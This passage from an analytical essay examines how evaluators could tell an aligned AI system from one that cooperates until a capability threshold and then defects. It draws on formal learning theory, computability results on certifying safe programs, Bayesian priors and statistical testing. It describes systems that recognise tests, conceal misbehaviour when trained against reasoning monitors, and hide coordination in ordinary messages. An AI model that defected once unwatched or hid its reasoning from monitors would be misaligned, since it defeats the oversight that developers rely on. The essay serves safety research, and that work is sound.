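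If T(*n* + 1) is also on her list, she can't tell from a D right after her declaration whether the system reacted to the verdict or would have turned at that level anyway. She could find out by taking two copies of the system that can't communicate and declaring one aligned after level 5 and the other after level 8. Under W the copies turn at levels 6 and 9, while under T(6) both turn at level 6.

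The system can react only to a verdict it can detect. If the evaluator privately believes A and changes nothing, a system of type W will keep cooperating, and she will be wrong forever. A public conjecture can therefore produce evidence that a private one can't. The standard definition of a method doesn't distinguish between the two.

She might therefore stage a declaration by telling the system it has passed and pretending to lift the controls while keeping hidden ones in place. If the system can't tell this from a real declaration, she may see the defection without suffering the harm. Otherwise, she has only added another test that the system can recognize as one.

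*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a similar program. A gatekeeper reads a program's code and allows it to run only if a fixed set of rules supplies a certificate of safety. The program searches for its own certificate and performs a forbidden operation if it finds one. If the rules are sound, meaning that they never certify an unsafe program, they can't certify this one, because it would find the certificate and perform the forbidden operation. The program therefore searches forever without doing anything forbidden, so it is safe even though the rules can't certify it.

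The program need not be much longer than the rules. Pérez-Acle built such programs for four simple certifiers, which were 64 to 409 characters long, and added fewer than 950 characters each time. Like these programs, a system of type W is harmless as long as nobody vouches for it. But Pérez-Acle's gatekeeper can read the code and withhold the certificate, whereas an evaluator who has only the record must either declare the system aligned or stay ignorant.

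### Looking inside

Santos-Grueiro proposes separating systems that behave alike by adding their internal states to the record. Each entry would contain an input, the system's response and some measurement of the computation that produced the response. Two hypotheses that predict the same responses may still predict different internal states. If they do in any test, they are no longer observationally equivalent.

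This moves the difficulty to the predictions, because "the system has bad goals" doesn't by itself imply anything about the numbers inside a neural network. Researchers would have to learn what bad goals look like inside systems whose goals they know, perhaps because they trained those systems to misbehave, and assume that the same pattern appears in others. Goodman's riddle applies to that assumption too, since a pattern that has accompanied deception at every level up to 20 may not accompany it at level 21. Santos-Grueiro doesn't claim that current tools for interpreting networks are good enough to provide robust guarantees.

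Written reasoning is easier to read than internal states, but a system may write it differently when someone is checking. According to Großmann, two 2025 papers, by Baker and colleagues and by Korbak and colleagues, found that monitoring a model's reasoning can help detect hidden misbehavior, but that training against the monitor can encourage concealment. He also cites work by Motwani and colleagues (2024) in which agents hid their coordination in ordinary-looking messages. If developers train a system until a detector reports no problems, the lack of reports is no longer good evidence that there are none.

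Researchers can also use access to a system's internals without having to recognize its goal. If they could find the internal state the system uses to detect that it is in a test, they could block that state and watch what the system does. This would turn a marked test into an unmarked one, but they would still need a way to check that they had found every such state.

### When the evaluator can read the program

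Suppose the evaluator has the complete program and can run it on any input. Two systems that would behave differently if they got the chance must differ somewhere in their code, so the evaluator has enough information, in principle, to tell the system with the unguarded internet connection from an aligned one. Pérez-Acle calls the remaining obstruction "computational, not informational", because the evaluator still has to work out what the code would do.

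Pérez-Acle considers programs that may run for an unlimited time and asks which requirements a gatekeeper can confirm from their code. A set of programs is *confirmable* if some procedure eventually accepts every program in the set and no others. The set of unsafe programs, which eventually perform a forbidden operation, is confirmable because the gatekeeper can run each one until it does so, but the set of safe programs is not confirmable.

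The proof uses programs that first run another computation and perform the forbidden operation only if that computation ends. Such a program is safe exactly when the computation never ends. A procedure that could confirm every safe program could therefore recognize every computation that runs forever, which Alan Turing's work on the halting problem rules out. In one of Pérez-Acle's examples, the program looks for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes. It is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians have not settled.

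Two other requirements are harder still, because neither compliance nor violation is confirmable. The first is that the program's published output must not depend on a secret, and the second is that the program must eventually answer every request. In the second case, a request that has gone unanswered for a year may still be answered tomorrow, and a program that has answered every request so far may fail to answer the next.

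These proofs are sound, but they concern procedures that have to work for all programs, so they don't show that any particular AI system is impossible to certify. If someone proves that one program is safe, the gatekeeper can add that proof to the rules. The theorem implies only that the rules will still miss other safe programs.

The difficult programs are also unusual. In a simulation with 2.2 million random programs, only 1.6 percent were unsafe. Watching each program for eight steps missed up to 30.2 percent of the unsafe ones, depending on program length, but watching for 128 steps missed none. Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstacle comes from adversarial programs rather than ordinary ones, and warns that the simulation doesn't estimate how deployed agents behave. The result offers limited reassurance about a scheming system, because such a system would not be a random program.

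### The cost of checking

A time limit makes the safety question answerable. If a program may run for only an hour, the gatekeeper can run it for an hour in a closed environment and see what happens. But Pérez-Acle proves that no checker can always be right and also run much faster than this on every program. For any faster checker, one can write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. In a small demonstration with eight checkers, only the one that simulated the program for the whole time limit was right every time.

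Real computers have finite memory, so safety on them is decidable in principle. However, a machine with *m* bits of memory has 2^*m* possible states, and a checker may need on the order of 2^*m* steps.

According to Großmann, Agarwal (2026) shows that checking a nontrivial alignment property over all inputs is NP-hard for feed-forward networks, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. For architectures that can carry out any computation, the same question is undecidable. Großmann notes that these are worst-case results and don't imply that every restricted system is hard to check.

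Yao proves a related result about computation time. For any logical formula with *m* true-or-false variables, one can build a policy that acts safely on exactly the inputs that make the formula true. The policy is safe on every input if and only if the formula is true for all 2^*m* inputs. Checking this for arbitrary formulas is *coNP-complete*. One unsafe input is enough to show a policy is unsafe, but nobody knows an efficient way to confirm safety in every case. The limit is computation time, because trying all the inputs would settle the matter.

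The theorem holds as long as one can evaluate the policy quickly on any single input, but Yao overstates what it shows. The proof covers error tolerances below 2^−*m*, which shrinks as *m* grows and is less than one in a billion from *m* = 30 on. A tolerance of one in a billion is therefore outside the hard region for larger systems, although Yao claims that it falls inside for any sufficiently complex system. For smaller *m* there are at most about 537 million inputs, and a computer could try them all. For larger *m*, about three billion tests on random inputs with no errors would give 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below one in a billion. This would be expensive, and it assumes that the system can't recognize the tests, but it is computationally possible.

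Two of Yao's other proofs fail. One is meant to show that the robustly safe settings of a network's parameters have zero volume. It assumes that a network's safety margin changes continuously with its parameters. But if a network's margin is larger than required, continuity implies that all networks with close enough parameters are safe too, and together their settings have positive volume. Yao's sample of 50,000 random policies contained about 186 that counted as safe under a looser definition.

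The other proof is meant to show that for any list of alignment techniques, there is a policy that none of them can align. But it only constructs a policy that is unsafe before anyone applies the techniques, and never establishes that the policy stays unsafe afterward. The claim fails if the list includes a technique that replaces every policy with one that always gives the same safe response. That technique aligns every system, though it also makes every system useless.

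That useless technique suggests a more practical approach, which is to accept fewer systems in exchange for better guarantees. Pérez-Acle shows that a gatekeeper that doesn't have to admit every safe program needs only a checkable list containing all the programs it must admit and none that are forbidden. Operating systems already do this. The eBPF verifier, for example, admits an extension to the kernel only if it can prove the extension safe, so it rejects some harmless ones.

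Such a list can exclude many safe models. Pérez-Acle tried the simplest one for safety, which admits only models that contain no forbidden operation. It admitted 71.9 percent of the safe models with three states but only 47.3 percent of those with five.

If developers could build a capable AI system in a form that such a list covers, a certificate would apply to every input, including opportunities they never gave the system. The system's goals would then matter much less. But the forbidden operation in Pérez-Acle's theorems is a specified event rather than a model of harm, so the developers would first have to write down exactly which actions count as defections.

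## From a clean record to a probability and a decision

Developers who have no certificate for a system still have to decide whether to let it reach the next capability level. An evaluator needs a probability for that decision as well as a conjecture, and she can't derive the probability from the record alone. She also needs a *prior*, the probabilities she assigns to the hypotheses before seeing any evidence. We again assume that A and the T(*k*) are the only possibilities.

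### Two priors, one clean record

Two evaluators each start by giving A a probability of one half. They differ only in how they spread the other half over the critical levels, and neither bases that spread on data about real systems.

- The first evaluator thinks that if the system is treacherous, it turns at level *k* with probability 2^−*k*.
- The second takes late turns more seriously. If the system is treacherous, she thinks, its critical level lies above *n* with probability 1/(*n* + 1).

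Each clean level eliminates one hypothesis, and the evaluator scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one. After ten clean levels, the first evaluator has 1/2 left for A and 1/2,048 for the surviving treacherous hypotheses together. Scaling up raises A to 1,024/1,025, or about 0.999, and T(11) rises from its initial 1/4,096 to 1/2,050, or about 0.0005. The second evaluator has 1/2 left for A and 1/22 for the surviving treacherous hypotheses, so A rises to 11/12, and T(11) rises from its initial 1/264 to 1/144, or about 0.007.

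| Clean levels so far | First evaluator: A | First: D at next level | Second evaluator: A | Second: D at next level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 in 4 | 0.5 | 1 in 4 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 1 in 2,050 | 0.917 | 1 in 144 |
| 30 | above 0.99999999 | 1 in 2 billion | 0.969 | 1 in 1,024 |

Suppose that a defection at the next level would do 1,000 times as much harm as the developers gain from a level at which the system cooperates. Continuing then has a positive expected value only if the probability of a defection is below 1/1,001. After ten clean levels, both evaluators have the same record, and both have considered A the most probable hypothesis since level 1. The first should proceed because her expected loss is about half the expected gain, but the second should stop because her expected loss is about seven times the gain.

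The two evaluators disagreed about level 11 from the start, because a clean record through level 10 can't change the ratio between the probabilities of A and T(11). Both before and after the tests, A is 2,048 times as probable as T(11) for the first evaluator and 132 times as probable for the second.

The starting probability of A matters too. If the second evaluator had given A 0.9 instead of 0.5 and spread the remaining 0.1 in the same way, she would estimate a 1 in 1,200 chance of a defection at level 11 and would proceed.

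### Costs that grow with capability

With these losses, neither evaluator would have allowed level 1, where both put the chance of defection at one in four. The second would need to see 30 clean levels before allowing another, but she could see levels 11 to 30 only by taking risks she calculates to be too high.

In practice, less is at stake at the early levels because a weak system can do less damage. But if the possible damage grows with capability, a longer clean record may not strengthen the case for continuing. The first evaluator's probability of a defection roughly halves with each clean level, so if the possible harm doubles with each level, her expected loss stays about the same. For the second evaluator, harm that grows with the square of the level is enough to cancel the benefit of the record.

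The calculation also covers only the next level. Suppose the harm stays fixed at 1,000 times the gain from one level, the first defection ends all further gains, and the second evaluator plans to continue until then regardless of what she observes. After ten clean levels, the plan's expected gain exceeds its expected harm if it covers at least 78 more levels. The plan also carries a 7 percent chance of disaster. She can therefore reach opposite verdicts from the same prior, depending on how far ahead she plans.

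### Giving every threshold the same chance

An evaluator who has no idea where a threshold might lie may want to give every T(*k*) the same probability, but under standard probability theory she can't do that and also give T a probability of one half. The rule of *countable additivity* requires the probability of T, which is "T(1) or T(2) or T(3) or ...", to be the sum of the separate probabilities. That sum would be infinite if each T(*k*) had the same positive probability, and zero if each had probability zero.

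Some philosophers and statisticians accept only *finite additivity*, which applies the rule only to finite lists. The evaluator may then give each T(*k*) probability zero and still give T probability one half. This is a version of the de Finetti lottery, which has infinitely many tickets, each equally likely to win.

Under her prior, ten clean levels eliminate ten hypotheses of probability zero, so A stays at one half, as it would after ten million. Even if the system is aligned, she will never come to believe it. Yet at every stage she gives a defection at the next level probability zero, so she would always agree to go on, even though she thinks a defection at some later level is as likely as not.

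*Beyond Finite Additivity* defends a rule that prohibits the de Finetti lottery but leaves open whether to adopt countable additivity. *Computable Bayesian Epistemology* argues for full countable additivity based on the limits of real reasoners. It proves that on a large class of spaces, no computable probability measure is merely finitely additive, and concludes that bounded agents cannot have such probabilities.

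Countable additivity has a drawback for the AI problem that is easy to overlook. Whatever prior the evaluator chooses, it forces the probability of a turn after level *n* to shrink toward zero as *n* grows. This is why a clean record raises the probability of A toward one. But the axiom doesn't determine how fast the probability of a late turn shrinks, and the two evaluators' decisions depended on that rate.

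### Convergence with probability one

Countable additivity also makes hard questions look easy. In a note to his paper on means-ends epistemology, Schulte reports a result from Kelly's 1996 book that for any set of rival hypotheses of the kind considered here and any countably additive probability measure, some method converges to the correct hypothesis with probability one. This holds even for questions that no method can reliably answer, such as whether a system defects finitely or infinitely often when it may produce any sequence of Cs and Ds.

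An evaluator who accepts a small chance of failure can use a fixed cutoff. If the system defects only finitely often, there is a level after which it never defects again. By countable additivity, she can therefore choose a level *n* late enough that she assigns a probability of less than one in a million to the system defecting finitely often but at least once after level *n*. She answers "finitely often" until she sees a defection after level *n*, and "infinitely often" from then on. She ends up wrong only in that unlikely case. If she instead keeps updating her probabilities and gives whichever answer is above one half, the probability that she fails to converge to the correct answer is zero.

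The imaginary adversary's streams are still possible, but the evaluator's prior assigns a total probability of zero to those that defeat her. The guarantee therefore describes what she should expect given her prior, and does not protect her against a system whose behavior falls in that zero-probability set. Schulte remarks that probability measures tend to erase the differences in difficulty that his theory is meant to measure.

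*Rethinking Convergence to the Truth* (2022) discusses a related complaint by the philosopher Gordon Belot. Bayesians, who represent belief by probabilities and update them on evidence, must be certain that they will converge to the truth, and Belot thinks this immodesty shows that something is wrong with their theory. Bayesians can escape the charge by giving up countable additivity or by using imprecise probabilities. Some critics reply that the topological notion of size Belot uses is irrelevant to probability theory. According to *Pride and Probability*, Kelly's version of the worry relies on the number of data streams instead of topology, and Kelly blames countable additivity.

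### Bayesians who fail on a clean record

Juhl and Kelly (1994), in *Realism, Convergence, and Additivity*, show how a seemingly reasonable Bayesian agent can fail at an easy problem. The agent has coherent probabilities and never gives a particular universal hypothesis probability zero unless the evidence refutes it. A trivial method would find out, on every possible stream, whether the hypothesis is true. The agent fails on uncountably many streams, but expects to succeed because it gives those streams a total probability of zero.

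The following AI example, which is not theirs, shows the same kind of failure. At each level the evaluator records whether the system cooperates and whether it is chatty or terse. She thinks an aligned system is chatty at each level with probability two thirds, independently of the other levels, while one waiting to turn is terse with probability two thirds. Otherwise her prior is the same as the second evaluator's.

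The system is aligned but terse at two levels out of three. Each terse level doubles the odds of treachery, and each chatty level halves them. After 30 clean levels, 20 of them terse, the system's manner has multiplied those odds by 2¹⁰ = 1,024, while the clean record has divided them by only 31. She now thinks treachery is 33 times as probable as alignment. If the pattern continues, she will approach certainty that the system is treacherous, even though it never defects. An evaluator who ignored the system's manner and conjectured A until the first D would have been right throughout.

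Before she started, she gave the set of all such streams probability zero because she was certain that an aligned system would be chatty about two thirds of the time in the long run. That certainty was her mistake, and it is consistent with the axioms of probability.

Other Bayesian evaluators can be reliable. John Earman conjectured that any problem with a reliable method also has a reliable method that works by Bayesian updating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Cory Juhl proved this in 1997 for problems with only two possible observations. The general case is still open. Juhl's result applies when the observations are coded as C or D, so an evaluator can then use Bayesian methods without giving up reliability if she picks a suitable prior. When only A and the T(*k*) are possible, any countably additive prior that gives each of them a positive probability is suitable.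 If the system is aligned, the probability of A approaches one, and if it isn't, the first D identifies the true hypothesis.

Bayesian updating also requires inquirers to drop a hypothesis as soon as the evidence contradicts it, but real inquirers may not notice at once when evidence contradicts a complicated theory. Kelly and Schulte showed in 1995 that this requirement can prevent even inquirers with enormous, uncomputable powers from reliably assessing certain hypotheses, though they might have succeeded by waiting for more data. The T(*k*) are simple enough to avoid this problem, but a detailed theory of an AI system's goals might not be.

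### Defections that happen by chance

So far, a system has either cooperated or defected at a given level. Suppose instead that at a fixed level it defects on each task with a small probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that *n* tests are all clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If this chance is 0.05, then *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is very close to 3/*n* for large *n*.

After 1,000 clean tests, the evaluator can therefore conclude with 95 percent confidence that the system defects on fewer than about 0.3 percent of tasks. This means that a system that defects on 0.3 percent or more would have had at most a 5 percent chance of passing. Concluding that the rate is below 0.3 percent with 95 percent probability would again require a prior.

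The bound is weak when the system will perform many tasks. A system whose defection rate is at the limit has a 5 percent chance of getting through 1,000 tests without defecting, so it has a 95 percent chance of defecting at least once in the next 1,000 tasks. Anyone who can't tolerate even one defection needs far more tests than the number of tasks the system will perform.

Test results can also easily fail to be independent. An evaluator who runs 50 scenarios 20 times each has 1,000 results, but if the system always responds to a given scenario the same way, she has only 50 independent observations. The bound then rises from 0.3 percent to nearly 6 percent.

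Retesting creates another problem. Suppose the developers retrain the system whenever it fails and then start a new series of 1,000 tests. If the failure rate stays at 0.3 percent despite the retraining, each series still has a 5 percent chance of being clean. Over 20 series, the chance that at least one is clean is 64 percent. Reporting only the last series would be misleading.

Above all, the bound applies only to the conditions that the tests randomly sample. If T(11) is true, the rate is zero at the first ten levels, and a million clean tests at level 10 put no limit on the rate at level 11. The bound also doesn't cover tasks outside the test set, or deployment if the system can recognize tests.

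### Statistical verifiability

The earlier definition of verifiability required certainty, which is too much to ask of random data. Genin and Kelly relax it by allowing a small chance of error. A hypothesis is *verifiable in chance* if, for every positive limit α on the chance of error, there is a method that meets two conditions:

1. If the hypothesis is false, the chance that the method accepts it is at most α at every sample size.
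2. If the hypothesis is true, the chance that the method accepts it approaches one as the sample grows.

The evaluator may choose α as small as she likes, but she must choose it before picking the method. A method that is never wrong would meet the limit for every α at once.

The hypothesis that a system never defects at the present level, so that its defection rate is exactly zero, is refutable in the statistical sense but not verifiable. However many clean tests an evaluator requires before she accepts it, a system with a low enough positive rate will almost always pass them. Genin and Kelly's example is the hypothesis that a coin is exactly fair, which can also be refuted but not verified.

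The claim that the rate is *below one in a thousand* is verifiable, though. If the true rate is 1 in 2,000, a large enough sample will show that it is below the limit. Allowing some tolerance therefore makes verification possible, as long as the conditions stay the same. In topological terms, the set of rates below the limit is open, while a rate of exactly zero is a single point with other rates arbitrarily close to it.

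Genin and Kelly's proof contains a recipe. After *n* tests, the evaluator accepts the claim if the observed share of cooperation exceeds 0.999 by at least

√(ln(π²*n*²/6α) / 2*n*).

This margin shrinks as *n* grows. If the claim is false, the chance of accepting it after *n* tests is at most 6α/(π²*n*²), and these bounds add up to α over all sample sizes. The recipe therefore satisfies a stronger condition than the definition requires. With α at 5 percent, she would need about 18.5 million tests without a defection before she first accepted the claim, whereas the 3/*n* rule needs about 3,000. The difference comes partly from limiting the total chance of error over all sample sizes and partly from an inequality that is loose for very low rates. The proof is meant only to show that a suitable method exists.

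The same theory covers convergence without a limit on errors. A statistical question is solvable in this weaker sense exactly when each answer is a countable union of closed sets, which is similar to the condition in Kelly's theorem for non-random data. For example, an evaluator can converge on whether the defection rate is zero or positive by answering "zero" until the first defection and "positive" from then on.

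More testing can make a protocol less likely to give the right answer. Suppose a system should pass only if it defects on fewer than one task in a thousand, and its actual rate is exactly one in a thousand, so it should fail. A protocol that runs 1,000 tests and allows no defections has a 63 percent chance of failing it. If the developers run 1,500 tests but allow one defection, the chance drops to 44 percent. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls this kind of drop a *chance reversal*. It is the statistical counterpart of giving up a truth for a falsehood. Konstantin Genin has shown that in many problems one can keep such reversals below any chosen size, though common statistical methods are prone to them.

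Genin and Kelly assume that the observations are independent and all follow the same distribution. A treacherous turn changes the distribution, so their theory, like the 3/*n* bound, applies to each capability level separately.

### Does efficiency justify a prediction?

Someone who distrusts priors might rely on Kelly's theorem instead, since it favors the aligned hypothesis on every clean record. Fitzpatrick argues that the theorem can't replace priors in this way, using an example from aviation. Accepted aerodynamics and a grue-like variant of it fit all past flights equally well, but the variant predicts that airworthy planes will start falling out of the sky tomorrow. Passengers need a reason to be confident about tomorrow's flight. Kelly assures them that by preferring the simpler theory they will reach the truth with the fewest unnecessary changes of mind. Fitzpatrick objects that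 this has nothing to do with which theory will predict better in the short run.

Kelly thinks a scientist should actually believe the theories that retraction-efficient methods select, because one who never takes her conjectures seriously may never settle on the truth. Fitzpatrick doesn't dismiss retraction efficiency as merely practical, but he argues that Kelly's view gives her a reason to believe as a means to a long-run goal, while people who board planes have a short-run goal.

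He considers two replies on Kelly's behalf. One is to assign whatever degrees of belief lead efficiently to the truth and use them as measures of confidence. This doesn't help, because the reason for having those degrees of belief would still concern the long run. Both evaluators with ten clean levels could claim to converge efficiently, and they disagree by a factor of 14 about level 11.

The better reply is that nobody has an adequate justification for confident predictions about unobserved events, so the lack of one is not a special failing of Kelly's theory. Fitzpatrick grants that there is no such justification at present but thinks prediction is too central to science for an account of scientific method to leave out. He is right if Kelly's theory is meant to be a complete account. The theorem still holds as a result about conjectures, and the remaining question is where confidence in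 predictions comes from.

Fitzpatrick mentions Elliott Sober's suggestion that background knowledge often justifies inferences that people credit to simplicity. This fits aviation well, since engineers know how wings produce lift and have no reason to expect that to change, but it fits AI less well because an evaluator's background knowledge may include Bostrom's reasons for expecting a system's behavior to change.

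### Fast answers and steady ones

In some problems, an evaluator has to trade speed against avoiding retractions. Schulte's simplest example is the one-shot riddle, in which a system either cooperates forever or turns at a known level, such as level 7. Waiting until level 7 to answer avoids any retraction but is slow. To converge as fast as possible, the evaluator has to give one of the two answers from the start, and she may have to retract it at level 7. Schulte thinks that an inquirer in this position has to strike a subjective balance.

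Oddly, the two aims conflict in this easy problem but agree in the harder, infinitely iterated riddle, where the natural rule serves both.

The conflict matters less for choosing how to act than for conjecturing which hypothesis is true. Both hypotheses in the one-shot riddle predict cooperation at levels 1 to 6, so the developers can use the system freely at those levels without knowing which is true, and put strict controls in place before level 7. They lose nothing if the evaluator gives no opinion during those six levels. If the threshold is unknown, they can't follow this plan, because any level might be the one that needs the controls.

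### One change of mind, whatever the harm

Schulte's definition of a retraction depends only on what a method conjectures before and after an observation. An evaluator who follows the natural rule retracts once whether the system turns at level 3 and sends an unauthorized email or turns at level 30 and takes over its developers' computers. In Genin and Kelly's classification, both changes are even progressive, because she replaces a falsehood with a truth.

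Counting retractions gives a perverse result if the defection ends the inquiry. The natural rule still returns T(30) for a record that ends with a D at level 30, but if nobody is left to write down the D, nobody applies the rule to that record. The evaluator's last conjecture was A, and she never retracted it, so she has made fewer retractions than a colleague whose system sent the email.

One could try to repair this by applying worst-case reasoning to harm instead. But T(*n* + 1) is still possible after any number *n* of clean levels, so every reliable evaluator who relaxes the controls once she conjectures A risks a defection immediately after she does so. Waiting doesn't remove that risk, and if harm grows with capability, waiting makes the worst case worse. An evaluator who never relaxes the controls avoids the risk but also gives up whatever she would have gained by relaxing them for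 an aligned system.

She needs probabilities to weigh these outcomes. Schulte leaves expected utility out of his hierarchy of aims because he wants to compare methods without relying on anyone's personal ranking of the possibilities. That's reasonable for a theory of inquiry, but a developer who has to choose between proceeding and stopping can't avoid such a ranking.

Developers can, however, make the decision depend less on it. After ten clean levels, the second evaluator put the chance of a defection at 1 in 144, so she would proceed if the harm from a defection were less than 143 times the gain from one more level. If the harm were 1,000 times the gain, controls that cut it to a seventh would be enough. They would affect her decision as much as 20 more clean levels, without the risk of collecting those levels first. If the controls also ensure that someone is still there to record the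 first D, the theorems about changing one's mind apply again.
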